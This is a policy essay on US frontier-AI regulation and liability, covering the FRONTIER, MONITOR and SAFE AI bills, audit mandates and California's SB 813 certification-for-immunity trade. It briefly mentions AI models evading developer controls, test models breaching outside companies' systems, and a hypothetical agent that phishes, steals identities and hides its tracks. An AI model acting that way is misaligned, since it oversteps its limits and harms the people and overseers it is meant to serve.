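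In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft would require audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Private "independent verification organizations" would conduct the audits, licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. These organizations resemble the certifiers in Ball's plan, but developers would have to use them. Days before the draft's release, President Trump had signed an executive order on voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Federal testing of the models would stay voluntary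 under the draft, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

The draft became the FRONTIER Act in July. Under the House text of *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), the question was whether a developer's plan, governance and safeguards achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation." That question is more demanding than the one in Illinois, because a developer that followed a bad plan perfectly could still fail. It is also harder to answer, and the bill left much of the answer to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. According to the *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section* (2026) from Trahan's office, the Under Secretary had 180 days to write minimum requirements for safety plans and rules for licensing auditors. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* objects that the bill created the office in a single line of its definitions, although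 so much of the law depended on it.

Industry groups disliked the audits for other reasons. NetChoice, which represents technology companies, warned that the June draft's "aggressive auditing regime" could put trade secrets at risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. In a statement on Capitol Releases, Freedman of Fathom welcomed FRONTIER and praised the idea of "a competitive market of independent verifiers" that answer for real-world outcomes.

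That market hardly exists yet. Americans for Responsible Innovation expected it to take years to build, and complained that the July bill would override state laws on catastrophic risk immediately. In the meantime, developers might have faced neither state rules nor working federal audits. The June draft had a similar weakness, since it would have suspended state laws on model development for three years. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal safety framework anyone had proposed, but judged it harmful on balance because it would block so many state laws.

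The shortage of testers is easier to manage under some duties than others. Auditing five frontier labs twice a year means ten audits, which a few competent firms could handle. But if all five update their models weekly, testing every version means 260 tests a year. So lawmakers have to decide which changes are big enough to need a new test, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office shows that the June draft defined a "material modification." Government testing would not remove the shortage. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that a federal test requirement is effective only if CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release.

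### Power to stop a release

In June 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for AI models to be tested as aircraft are, and for the government to have the power to block the release of dangerous ones. A new airliner can't carry passengers until a regulator has certified its design against published standards. The analogy fits the timing of the test and who makes the final decision. It fits the standards less well, because aviation regulators wrote theirs over decades of flights and crashes.

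Anthropic has promoted a set of policy proposals to lawmakers since the same month, and in October Politico obtained a draft bill based on them. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any such danger within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results.

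The damage figures match California's, but the word "imminent" makes a large difference. If a model gave a terrorist group real help with a weapon that takes a year to build, the government would have to argue about whether the risk was imminent. The attack on the hospital would probably fall below the threshold. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is now. A law that lists the only grounds for blocking a model can have that effect if it displaces broader powers the government might otherwise use. Anthropic said it would revise the bill after safety advocates made criticisms of this kind (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

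The proposals now in Congress go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Jacobs, Celeste Maloy (a Utah Republican) and Don Beyer (a Virginia Democrat). All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so they avoid the objection that most damaged the June draft. That change may have lost some Republican support, since Obernolte has not formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act.

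FRONTIER is the least prescriptive. The July version already included a power to suspend a model's development or deployment, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supported it. Americans for Responsible Innovation nevertheless complained that developers would decide what to release. Both descriptions can be correct if the developer decides first and the government can step in only later. MONITOR would instead require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

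The choice between requiring approval before release and making the agency act to block a release matters most when the agency is short of staff. If developers need approval, an overworked agency delays safe models along with dangerous ones, and hospitals wait longer for tools that could help defend their networks. If the agency must act to block a release, its delays allow dangerous models to be released. Lawmakers who expect a staff shortage have to decide which of these risks to accept. Delay seems preferable for models that could help kill thousands of people, but it is harder to defend for the many updates that add nothing dangerous.

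The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before the companies use them internally or release them. Testing before internal use is an important addition because models under test entered outside companies' systems in the summer of 2026, and a check at public release would have come too late to prevent this. SAFE's evaluators could cause such a breach themselves if they tested a model on a badly isolated network, so a law that requires more testing also needs rules for containing the models. The draft would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities, and require human oversight of AI research.

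Most of SAFE's provisions would start only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. By Ball's estimate of falling costs, a capability that costs $100 million to produce when the bill passes would cost around $3 million when regular testing began. The White House has set a much shorter deadline. Hashim and colleagues report that its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. They describe MONITOR's approval system as effectively a formal version of the Trump administration's current approach.

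### What the mandates do to lawsuits

None of the state laws offers developers legal protection in return for compliance. Illinois legislators amended SB 315 to specify that it doesn't give private citizens a right to sue, and only the attorney general can enforce it. New York's law has a similar clause. These clauses stop the hospital patient from suing over a missing audit alone, but they don't remove the patient's ordinary negligence claim.

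A mandate may well make that claim easier to win, because violating a safety statute is strong evidence of negligence. The patient's lawyers can read the published plan to learn what the developer promised, and may be able to use an audit to check whether it kept the promise, if they can get the report. A favorable audit would also help the developer's defense. SB 1047 would have made the quality of a developer's safety plan, and how faithfully the developer followed it, relevant but not decisive in judging whether it took reasonable care.

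The EU covers safety testing and liability in separate laws. The AI Act contains no rule on compensating victims, and the Commission withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability in 2025. But a revised product liability directive treats software as a product, and member states have until December 9, 2026 to put it into national law.

The federal proposals differ more. The Great American AI Act would have suspended state rules on how developers build and evaluate frontier models but left state product liability law in place, according to the American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. Of the three later proposals, Hashim and colleagues single out only SAFE for its liability rule, which would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Under that rule, a company would have a much simpler claim if a model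 entered its systems during a test. The rule might not help the hospital patient, because the model that wrote the malicious software did what its user asked.

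## The argument that the trade is lighter and adapts faster

Supporters of a shield tend to see a mandate as the worst of both systems: a slow regulator would tell developers what to do, and the courts could still punish them afterwards. Ball makes the fullest case for the trade. It rests on four premises:

1. Government agencies write rules too slowly for AI, while competing private certifiers can revise theirs quickly.
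2. Lawsuits are a bad way to govern the misuse of a general-purpose technology.
3. A voluntary scheme is less coercive than a mandate, and it lets companies compare certification with the existing law.
4. One bad court ruling could set American developers back in their competition with China.

A person could accept any one of these and reject the rest, and some of them have little to do with lawsuits.

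### Slow agencies and quick certifiers

Recent history gives some support to the claim that certifiers can adapt faster than legislatures. In 2024, developers began to release "reasoning" models, which gain much of their ability from extra training after the main training run. Ball points out that many thresholds lawmakers had already drafted would not have covered these models, although the models were plainly at the frontier. A legislature might need a year to fix such a mistake, while a certifier could publish a new standard within weeks.

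Ball also doubts agencies because they adopt new technology late, and he thinks any body that oversees AI will have to use a lot of it. Congress may also refuse to fund such a body. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces US export controls on AI chips, had bipartisan support for that work but still lacked the money and computer systems to do it properly when Ball wrote in 2025. A single regulator would also give every profession threatened by AI one place to lobby, perhaps for a rule that a licensed lawyer or doctor must review a model's output. He is less worried about hiring, because the US and British AI safety institutes attracted able experts.

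Hadfield and Clark make a similar case in *Regulatory Markets*. They expect private regulators to invent new tools, such as software that automatically samples a bank's transactions and checks how its AI is performing, and they doubt the public sector would build them. But under their proposal, companies must hire a private regulator. The flexibility comes from letting private bodies choose and revise the testing methods, which lawmakers can also allow under a mandate.

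The Great American AI Act took this approach. The government would have decided how safe was safe enough, and developers would have had to let private verifiers check whether they met that standard. The draft also preserved victims' common-law claims. Trahan's office, in *Frequently Asked Questions Great American AI Act (discussion draft)* (2026), defended the private verifiers as "inherently more agile than a federal regulator." When the draft became the FRONTIER Act, Freedman of Fathom praised it because AI "moves faster than any law can keep up with," according to Capitol Releases. Ball had made the same argument for a voluntary scheme. Even the much less ambitious Illinois audit can adapt somewhat. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that the auditor's yearly report must recommend improvements to the developer's compliance.

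Ball's worry about money would apply to a mandate too. The June draft authorized $100 million a year for CAISI, up from $15 million, and let it pay technical experts more than the usual government scale. But an authorization only permits spending, and Congress could neglect CAISI as it neglected the export-control bureau. Ball's commission would also need funding, though less.

A shield also makes slow standards more dangerous. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, warn that a safe harbor would greatly reduce developers' incentive to take precautions that nobody expressly requires. Suppose a developer learns in March of a new trick that gets its model to write malware that targets hospitals, and its certifier will not update its standards until January. The developer would have less reason to fix the problem right away if certification shielded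 it from victims' lawsuits, unless it feared that a court would call the delay gross negligence. Certifiers would therefore have to update their standards faster under a shield than under a mandate that still allows lawsuits.

### Telephones, electricity and intelligence

Ball expects AI to become a foundation for the rest of the economy, like telephones and electricity, and thinks the law should treat it the same way. If someone uses a telephone to defraud thousands of people, the victims cannot sue the phone company, and no one sues a power company because a criminal's computer ran on its electricity. AI providers would likewise be exempt from liability for their customers' misuse, but they would stay liable for their own failures. A power company may have to pay when a badly maintained line starts a fire, and Google should pay if it runs a data center so carelessly that the building explodes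 and damages a neighbor's house.

Ball grants that many of these industries are among the most heavily regulated in the American economy. He says they are protected because statutes and regulation deal with the harms better than tort suits do. On that reasoning, the precedent is for combining legal protection with compulsory regulation. Ball's plan would instead protect developers in exchange for following rules they had chosen to accept and could opt out of at any time. The analogy therefore supports adding legal protection to a mandate more than it supports a voluntary trade.

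Developers also have more control over misuse than phone companies do. A phone company connects calls without knowing what the callers will say, while a frontier developer can train its model to refuse dangerous requests and can monitor customers for suspicious use. Ball's own list of safeguards includes usage monitoring and defenses against attempts to trick the model, and he thinks only the developer can take primary responsibility for them. Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that nobody can make a gun that works for home defense but not for murder, whereas AI developers are building safeguards to separate good uses from bad ones.

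The electricity comparison fits open-weight models better, because their developers cannot monitor use and anyone can remove the safeguards. Ball fears that courts would always find the developer of such a model careless, since it could have taken more precautions by keeping the model closed. That would amount to strict liability. Weil's account of how courts behave suggests this is less likely. After a road accident, courts ask whether the driver was drunk or speeding, not whether the driver needed an SUV. By analogy, a court would probably ask whether the developer ran the usual tests before release, without questioning the decision to publish the model.

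Courts generally limit liability to harms the defendant could reasonably have foreseen. Ball's other objection is that this limit would barely protect a company that sells intelligence. A railroad can be misused in only so many ways, but people use intelligence in everything they do, so the company could foresee almost any harm. Ball imagines that humans still have the minds of apes until someone finds a spring whose water gives people full human intelligence, fences it off and sells the water. Ball asks whether the seller should be liable for everything anyone does with human intelligence for all time.

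Surely not, but negligence law would require a victim to show that the seller skipped a reasonable precaution and that taking it would have prevented the harm. The parable is a stronger objection to strict liability, which does not require proof of carelessness.

Even so, the strict-liability bill that Weil helped design, Rhode Island's SB 358, is much narrower than the parable. It applies when a model does something that would be a tort if a human did it, and neither the user nor a company that modified the model intended or could have foreseen it. Weil's example in *The Case for AI Liability* is an agent that, when asked to start a profitable internet business, sends phishing emails, steals people's identities and covers its tracks. The bill doesn't cover deliberate misuse, such as using a model to attack a hospital, and Ball's shield mainly concerns misuse of that kind. So a legislature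 could adopt both proposals with little conflict.

Weil's broader argument for liability does cover misuse. A customer who dislikes a model's risks can switch to another, but the hospital patient never chose the model and cannot switch. Weil expects that unless developers have to pay for harm to people like the patient, they will spend too little on preventing it. Ball partly agrees. He thinks any sound system must make developers bear a meaningful share of the harm their products do to others, but he would rather do this through certification than through the courts.

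Ball's practical complaints about courts are easier to accept. Under present law, judges and juries with no expertise in AI may write the first detailed safety standards, in whatever order accidents bring the cases. Weil and Arnold reply that courts decide after the harm, when everyone knows more. They do know more about the accident, but a jury could learn exactly which test a developer skipped and still be a poor judge of whether the test was worth running. Under strict liability, juries would largely not have to decide that, so doubts about juries support Weil's rule as much as Ball's. Under the shield, juries would still have the difficult job of deciding whether a certified developer was careless or grossly negligent.

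Plaintiffs also tend to sue whoever has the most money. Ball's example is Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese startup called Monica AI marketed mainly to Western customers. It used models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If Manus had harmed someone, Anthropic would have been by far the easiest target, however small its share of the blame. Weil and Arnold would let companies agree on who pays, so Anthropic could require a startup to cover Anthropic's losses. But that agreement would be of little use if the startup had no money or Anthropic could not collect. Ball is right that this is unfair, although lawmakers could fix it by making each company pay only for its own share of the fault.

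Lawsuits are also an expensive way to help victims. Ball compares the roughly 50% of tort compensation that reaches victims with an estimated 85% under the federal vaccine injury program. These figures support replacing lawsuits with a compensation fund, but his plan does not include one. They are also largely irrelevant to deterrence, because a developer that expects to lose $10 million has the same reason to be careful no matter who receives the money.

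### Who would stay out

A voluntary scheme is less coercive for developers. Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* welcomed California's version for this reason, but warned that the freedom might not last. FINRA, the private body that oversees American stockbrokers, grew out of voluntary associations and gradually acquired formal powers from the government. In 2024, a federal appeals court found that it had overstepped by expelling a brokerage without adequate government oversight. The plan is also voluntary only for developers, because the hospital patient loses a legal claim without having agreed to the scheme.

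Ball hopes that letting developers choose will serve as a market test of whether certification works better than the tort system. Their choices would show which system they prefer, but they might prefer certification because it is safer or just because it is cheaper for them. To learn which system better protects the public, a legislature would have to compare the harm done by certified and uncertified developers. That comparison would prove very little, because there are about five frontier labs and each would choose its own group.

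The more serious problem is that the least careful developers can stay out. Whether they would depends on how much they have to fear from lawsuits. Take the earlier example, in which $10 million of testing and safeguards cuts the expected harm from an attack from $30 million to $10 million. Suppose that victims manage to win only a quarter of the cases they deserve to win, so that a developer that skips testing expects to pay $7.5 million in damages. Suppose also that it expects $4 million in legal fees and mistaken verdicts whether it tests or not. A full shield removes all of these costs, and a weaker one removes half of the $4 million. The developer then faces these expected costs:

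| | Skip testing | Test, no certificate | Test, full shield | Test, weaker shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer that takes lawsuits seriously | $11.5 million | $14 million | $10 million | $12 million |
| Developer that gives lawsuits half that weight | $5.75 million | $12 million | $10 million | $11 million |

Without a shield, neither developer runs the tests, even though they would prevent harm worth twice their cost. Under the full shield, only the first developer tests, and under the weaker shield, neither does. A mandate with adequate penalties would lead both to test.

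With these numbers, the full shield makes a serious developer test only if victims win between about 20% and 33% of the cases they should win. Below that range, lawsuits are too small a threat and the developer declines the trade. Above it, the developer would test anyway to avoid damages, so the shield leads to no extra testing. The range is wider when legal fees and mistaken verdicts cost more, because a certificate removes those costs and testing alone does not. A strong shield therefore works best when litigation is expensive and unpredictable even for careful companies. It works badly when victims cannot trace the harm, or when the developer could not pay the damages or expects its next model to matter more than any lawsuit.

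The last case worries Leicht. In his Dispatch article *Don't Outsource AI Governance Just Yet*, he adds that private certifiers would have no authority to stop such a company before it released the model.

Some developers might join for reasons other than legal protection. Ball expects business customers to value a certificate, and insurers might ask for one. But a developer that would seek certification to satisfy its customers does not need legal protection as well, and granting it would take away victims' claims without adding any testing.

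Fathom, which sponsored California's SB 813, no longer supports voluntary participation for the worst risks. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* (2026) says that catastrophic stakes are "too high to leave participation optional." That category covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and AI that improves itself. Fathom would keep a voluntary system for other harms to people and property, with legal clarity as one of the rewards. This division is sensible because the selection problem matters most where a single careless developer could do enormous damage.

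Industry resistance to a mandate has also weakened. In September 2026, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, endorsed the part of the FRONTIER Act that would require independent audits. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, the company had not previously supported such a federal mandate. Lawmakers have less reason to offer developers legal protection in exchange for audits that one of the largest says it would accept anyway, although a company may support a bill partly to shape it.

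### One bad ruling and the race with China

Ball argued in April 2025 that every month matters in the competition with China, and that a single ruling could easily delay American developers by far more than a month. Frazier (2025), in *We're Not Ready for AI Liability*, called suits like Megan Garcia's "unquestionably warranted" but feared that judges without technical expertise would shape AI in ways they did not intend. He was at least as worried about state legislatures, which were then considering most of the country's more than 1,000 AI bills. Small companies often lack the compliance teams that large labs use to keep track of such laws.

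In September 2025, Frazier told a House subcommittee that one state's rules on AI training would affect the model everyone gets, because a lab cannot afford 50 separate training runs. By contrast, California can ban the sale of pork from pigs raised in certain conditions without changing the pork that other states eat. *Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier* proposes that Congress govern the development of frontier models and that states regulate how people use them. The venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI companies, reaches the same conclusion by pointing to competition with China: "Fragmentation at home means losing ground abroad."

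Weil had already replied to Frazier's article in June 2025, about a week after it appeared. He argued that Frazier treated liability as another set of rules to comply with. Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm it causes in every state, but it doesn't face different instructions from each state about how to train a model. The basic elements of negligence are also much the same across the country. Weil sees a case for a federal liability law, but not for removing state liability without replacing it, as the ten-year moratorium then before Congress would have done.

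On damages, Weil's argument is stronger than Frazier's. Juries in Texas and California might disagree about what testing is reasonable, but a developer can satisfy both by meeting the stricter standard, without training two models. Frazier's objection is stronger against state rules that contradict one another. So far, states have mostly avoided contradictory rules for frontier models. DLA Piper finds the laws of California, New York and Illinois so similar that they arguably amount to a national standard.

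A state shield would do little about fragmentation, since a California certificate might not protect a developer in a Texas court. Ball prefers a federal scheme partly for this reason. Lyons (2025), in *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes*, argues that special penalties for AI would deter people from using it and favor large companies over startups. He would rather rely on the general principles that govern all harmful conduct. Applied consistently, his argument also counts against a special exemption for AI.

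There is some evidence that liability can damage an industry. American courts greatly expanded it in the 1960s and 1970s, and in the 1980s makers of vaccines, aircraft and sports equipment could not afford insurance or sometimes could not get it at all. But this followed two decades of change in most states, and legislatures later responded with caps on damages and stricter rules of evidence. One ruling would rarely have such an effect, because a trial verdict does not bind other courts and a company can appeal. Ball himself says that vanishingly few tort cases reach trial. Neither he nor Frazier names a frontier model that a lawsuit has delayed.

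A National Law Review article arguing for a moratorium reports that changes in liability can affect innovation significantly, but not always in straightforward ways. Weil argues that developers would slow down only when their expected liability approached the benefits of their models, which is when society should want them to. But developers do not collect all of those benefits, so they might slow down too early. Nuclear power is a warning for both sides. Congress capped the industry's liability in 1957 but still tightened its safety rules heavily later, and Weil thinks the combination almost entirely stifled the industry.

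The Manus example probably best supports Ball's fear about China. An injured American could sue Anthropic far more easily than Monica AI or Alibaba, so liability would fall more heavily on American developers even if the law treated everyone alike. Weil concedes that courts may struggle to collect from foreign companies with few assets in the United States, and that strict liability might lead some developers to move abroad. He suggests treaties under which countries enforce each other's judgments, but China has little reason to sign one.

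### What a shield is needed for

Speed is a reason to let private bodies choose and revise the testing methods, but lawmakers can let them do this under a mandate too. Fear of 50 conflicting state laws is a reason for a single federal rule, which could be a shield, a mandate or the federal liability law that Weil would accept. Competition with China is a reason to keep costs down for American developers. A shield is one way to do that, though a mandate with modest requirements might cost them little.

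Only the complaint about misuse suits supports limiting lawsuits in particular. It is most persuasive for common, smaller claims, where even careful developers might face large legal bills. Weil and Arnold accept that limiting liability may be justified where courts would often blame the wrong party, and they worry least about litigation over rare, extreme events. That favors something like Ball's capped shield for ordinary misuse, preferably with a fund for victims, and no protection for catastrophes. The preference for voluntary schemes adds to the case only where lawmakers cannot pass a mandate. Illinois has already passed one, and the three federal proposals that Hashim and colleagues compare are also mandates.

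## The charge of giving immunity away, and California's SB 813

Opponents of the trade say it gives immunity away, because victims lose their right to sue and the public gets only a certificate from a private body that the developer chose and paid. California's SB 813 is the best test of this charge so far. It was the first bill to offer the trade, and lobbyists, trial lawyers and legislative staff argued over it for almost a year and a half. It became law in September 2026, after its author had removed the legal protection.

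When SB 813 was introduced in February 2025, it dealt with how long occupational therapists must keep patient records, according to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). On March 26 its author, State Senator Jerry McNerney, replaced that text with a plan for certifying AI. The plan offered certified developers "certain legal protections," according to his office's announcement, *McNerney Introduces Bill to Establish Safety Standards for Artificial Intelligence*, which included endorsements from Hadfield and Ball. Ball said that asking existing institutions to design rules for advanced AI was like asking the ancient Greeks to write a Beethoven piano sonata.

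### What the certificate would have done in court

Under the March text, the state attorney general would have licensed the certifiers. Each applicant had to submit a plan for auditing AI products and for handling the most serious risks, including cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and models that act on their own. The attorney general could reject an applicant with a bad plan but could not change the plan. A license lasted three years.

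The legal protection took only two sentences. A defendant sued over an injury or property damage caused by an AI model or application could raise the affirmative defense that the product held a certificate at the time of the injury. The defense would not apply to intentional misconduct.

SB 813's defense was much broader than Ball's shield, which mainly concerns misuse by customers and which a developer loses by being reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The bill's defense covered malfunctions as well as misuse, and a reckless developer could still use it. The text also didn't limit the defense to developers. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a staff analysis for the bill's first hearing, concluded that it would protect deployers, meaning companies that use someone else's AI, and even end users.

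The difference is clearest in the case of the hospital whose AI agent orders ten times the correct dose of a drug. Under the narrower wording of Ball's plan, the patient could apparently sue the developer, and nothing would stop a suit against the hospital. Under SB 813, a certificate would have blocked the claim against the developer and probably the one against the hospital. In the case of the criminal attack on the hospital, the patient could have lost under SB 813 even after showing that the developer knew its safeguards were failing, because ignoring a known danger is usually recklessness, not intent.

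The defense also depended on whether the developer was certified on the date of the injury. If a certifier withdrew its certificate a week after an accident, the victim still had no claim. A coalition of consumer, technology-policy and child-safety groups gave the example of an armed AI drone that accidentally shoots down a passenger plane. The coalition wrote that the developer would keep its defense even if the certifier had already begun to withdraw the certificate and the attorney general was already taking action against the certifier.

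### Would a certified company stop being careful?

The committee's staff liked the idea of independent experts checking developers, and suggested that the trust of customers and government buyers might be enough reward for passing. But they objected to the legal protection, which they expected to make companies less careful than they are under present law.

Their argument begins with negligence law, which gives a company a financial reason to look for dangers and fix them for as long as its product is in use. Once a certificate blocks lawsuits, the company has little financial reason to do more than the certifier requires. Weil and Arnold have the same worry about safe harbors. The California Senate Judiciary Committee compared SB 813, which in effect set a maximum level of care, with SB 1047, the testing bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, which would have set a minimum.

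The bill's text gave supporters a fairly good reply to this. Certifiers had to check for "heightened care," which suggests more than the reasonable care that negligence law requires. They also had to explain how developers would report incidents, which updates would need a new certificate, and what would happen to a developer that stopped complying. A certified developer would therefore still gain from any precaution its certifier noticed and cared about.

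The committee's argument also assumes that the fear of lawsuits produces more care than a certifier would demand. That is plausible for car accidents, where the victim knows whose car it was, but much less so for malicious software, since the victim may never learn which model wrote it. In the earlier cost example, even the developer that took lawsuits seriously skipped testing until it could get a full shield in return. For such a company, doing the minimum for a certificate would be an improvement. But SB 813 offered the same defense for both kinds of harm, so it would have weakened the law where lawsuits already work well.

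The committee's staff also wrote that, because only intentional misconduct could defeat the defense, a deployer would be better off not examining a certified product for dangers. If it never looked, nobody could show that it had caused harm on purpose. This effect is probably small, as the committee's own main example suggests.

### The self-driving fleet

In the example, a developer has its self-driving software certified and sells it to a fleet operator. The operator notices serious safety problems but still sends its vehicles onto public streets, and one kills a pedestrian. Under the March text, the pedestrian's family could not hold either company liable. The attorney general could revoke the certifier's license, but that would not help the family. The staff noted that the only party left to blame might be the attorney general, for having licensed the certifier.

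Their reading of the bill seems right. Courts generally treat a harm as intended only if the defendant wanted it or was practically certain it would follow. A company that knows its cars sometimes fail to stop for people is reckless, but it doesn't intend a particular death.

But this weakens the argument about deliberate ignorance. If the fleet company keeps its defense even after it notices the problems, it has little to fear from looking for them. A deployer would gain from ignorance only if an inspection might reveal something so bad that a court would call the resulting deaths intentional. The more likely danger is that the company would find the problems and have no financial reason to fix them.

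The example is a strong argument against protecting deployers, but a weaker one against protecting developers. Under Ball's plan, the family could sue the fleet company, which is easy to identify and probably insured. Since the company would have to pay, it would have a reason to keep the cars off the road or to demand better software from the developer.

The result changes if the fleet company could not have noticed the fault but the developer would have found it with ordinary testing. The family's best claim is then against the developer. SB 813 would have blocked that claim, but the misuse-only version of Ball's shield would not.

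In the committee's second example, a certified chatbot encourages a user to commit suicide. Another California bill, SB 243, proposed to give families a specific right to sue chatbot companies, and a certificate under SB 813 would have restricted that right. Suits like those of Garcia and the Raines would have faced the same defense if the product had been certified.

### A sponsor that hoped to become a certifier

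The committee also expected certifiers to attract customers by being lenient, the problem Ball's revocation rule tries to solve. SB 813 had a weaker version of that rule. The attorney general could revoke a license if, for example, the certifier systematically failed to follow its plan or a product it had certified caused "significant harm." The consumer coalition complained that a certifier could break its plan repeatedly, as long as the failures were not systematic. Revocation was also the only penalty in the bill.

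The bill required certifiers to be independent of the AI industry but didn't say how independent. Each would audit its own board and funding every year and send the results to the attorney general. The staff doubted that the attorney general's office had the capacity to monitor certifiers continuously.

Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored the bill, made this more awkward because it hoped to issue the certificates itself. In California, sponsoring a bill means promoting it and working with its author. Fathom told the committee that it was one of only a handful of organizations likely to qualify as certifiers. The coalition wasn't sure that any other organization in the country could meet the bill's requirements.

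In its defense, Fathom says in a statement published with its *Open Letter* that it is funded by philanthropists and takes no corporate donations. That is a good reason to think Fathom was not acting for the AI companies. It is weaker evidence of how Fathom would behave as a certifier, because certifiers earn money from the developers they approve, and a nonprofit also has to pay its staff. McNerney's announcement described the certifiers as nonprofits, but the March text would have let the attorney general license any "entity" that qualified.

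If very few organizations could qualify as certifiers, they would have less need to compete by being lenient. But the attorney general would find it harder to revoke a license, because developers might have no other certifier to use. The coalition read the bill as requiring the attorney general to license at least one certifier even if no applicant was good enough. A single certifier whose income depended on five or so frontier labs would have plenty of reason to please them.

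Leicht, writing in The Dispatch, worried that in the longer term, governments that leave the details to private bodies would have less reason to stay in touch with experts and learn what is happening in AI themselves. They would then be less able to judge the certifiers or to take over if private oversight failed.

### The trial lawyers' argument

The Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents lawyers who sue on behalf of injured people, argued that the defense was unnecessary when certifiers did their job and harmful when they didn't. Courts already consider whether a company followed industry standards, so a developer that met a certifier's good standards could cite that as evidence that it was careful, even without the defense. If the standards were poor, the group argued, following them should not protect a developer from liability.

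This is the best short argument against the March text, but it overlooks that a developer with a strong case may still spend years in court, and that a jury may get the answer wrong. A defense that ends a case early is therefore valuable even when the certifier's standards are excellent. Reason Foundation favored SB 813 partly because certification would make the law more predictable and protect developers from frivolous suits.

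Suppose ten people sue certified developers over injuries worth $5 million each. In eight of the cases, the standards were good and the developer met them, so it should win. In the other two, the standards were too weak and a court would find the developer careless. Without a shield, each of the eight cases costs the developer $1 million to defend, and a jury wrongly awards $5 million in one of them. A defense that ended all ten cases immediately would save developers $13 million in those eight, but it would also deny $10 million to the two people with valid claims.

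So a shield can matter even when standards are good, contrary to what the trial lawyers claimed. But in this example, much of the developers' certainty comes from blocking the claims of the two people whose claims are valid. Those two cases are also the most useful for safety, because developers who lost them would learn not to rely on a weak standard. With the defense, the weak standard would stay in use until the certifier or the attorney general noticed it.

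The trade looks better if someone competent checks the standards in advance, because fewer valid claims would then be lost. A group of academics and other AI experts who supported SB 813 told the committee that certifiers could write strong standards and still answer to government leaders. But under the March text, the attorney general could not modify a certifier's plan, and the California Chamber of Commerce doubted that the attorney general's office had the right technical expertise. The group's main argument, like Ball's, was that AI changes too fast for traditional agencies. That argument supports having certifiers, but not letting their certificates defeat a lawsuit.

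### The industry turns down the offer

Industry groups opposed SB 813 despite the charge that it gave immunity away. Before the April 2025 hearing, the bill's registered supporters were Fathom and 21 individuals. The Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, TechNet and Chamber of Progress, joined the trial lawyers and the consumer coalition in opposing it. No AI company registered a position.

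The business groups raised different objections. The Chamber thought the attorney general was the wrong official to approve certifiers and wanted objective definitions of terms such as "heightened care" and "significant harm." TechNet wanted California to use existing bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. Both complained that the bill gave industry too small a role in the certifiers. In the letters the committee quoted, neither objected to the protection from lawsuits.

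Their opposition suggests that many companies valued the protection less than critics assumed, or at least thought it wasn't worth the trouble of a new set of California standards. A company might reasonably fear that the voluntary standards would later become compulsory, and the defense applied only to injury and property claims in one state. But the Chamber and TechNet represent many businesses besides frontier developers, so their opposition is weak evidence of how much OpenAI or Anthropic valued the protection.

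The consumer coalition asked McNerney to remove the shield altogether. It thought there were other ways to persuade developers to accept oversight, but it preferred a mandate, with lawmakers regulating AI like other products that can cause substantial harm.

### From a defense to a presumption

McNerney agreed to major amendments, and the Judiciary Committee passed the bill 10–0 on April 29. The new text, dated May 1, protected only developers and replaced the affirmative defense with a rebuttable presumption that a certified product's developer had taken reasonable care. It required the attorney general to write conflict-of-interest rules and minimum requirements for certifiers' plans. It also clarified that certificates applied to particular models and applications, whereas Ball had wanted certifiers to assess whole companies.

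The change from a defense to a presumption removed nearly all of the protection. A victim could overcome the presumption with "admissible evidence the court finds contrary to the presumption." A victim who sues for negligence already has to present evidence that the developer was careless. If that evidence was also enough to defeat the presumption, the certificate would have added little to the victim's burden. The certificate might still have helped a developer in a close case or persuaded some lawyers not to sue. The presumption also covered only reasonable care, so it probably would not have protected a developer against a strict liability claim.

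After the amendments, the family in the fleet example could sue the company that put the dangerous cars on the road, and the certificate would have no effect on the suit. The family could also sue the developer if they had evidence that it had tested the software badly. These changes met most of the committee's objections, but they left developers with much less reason to seek certification.

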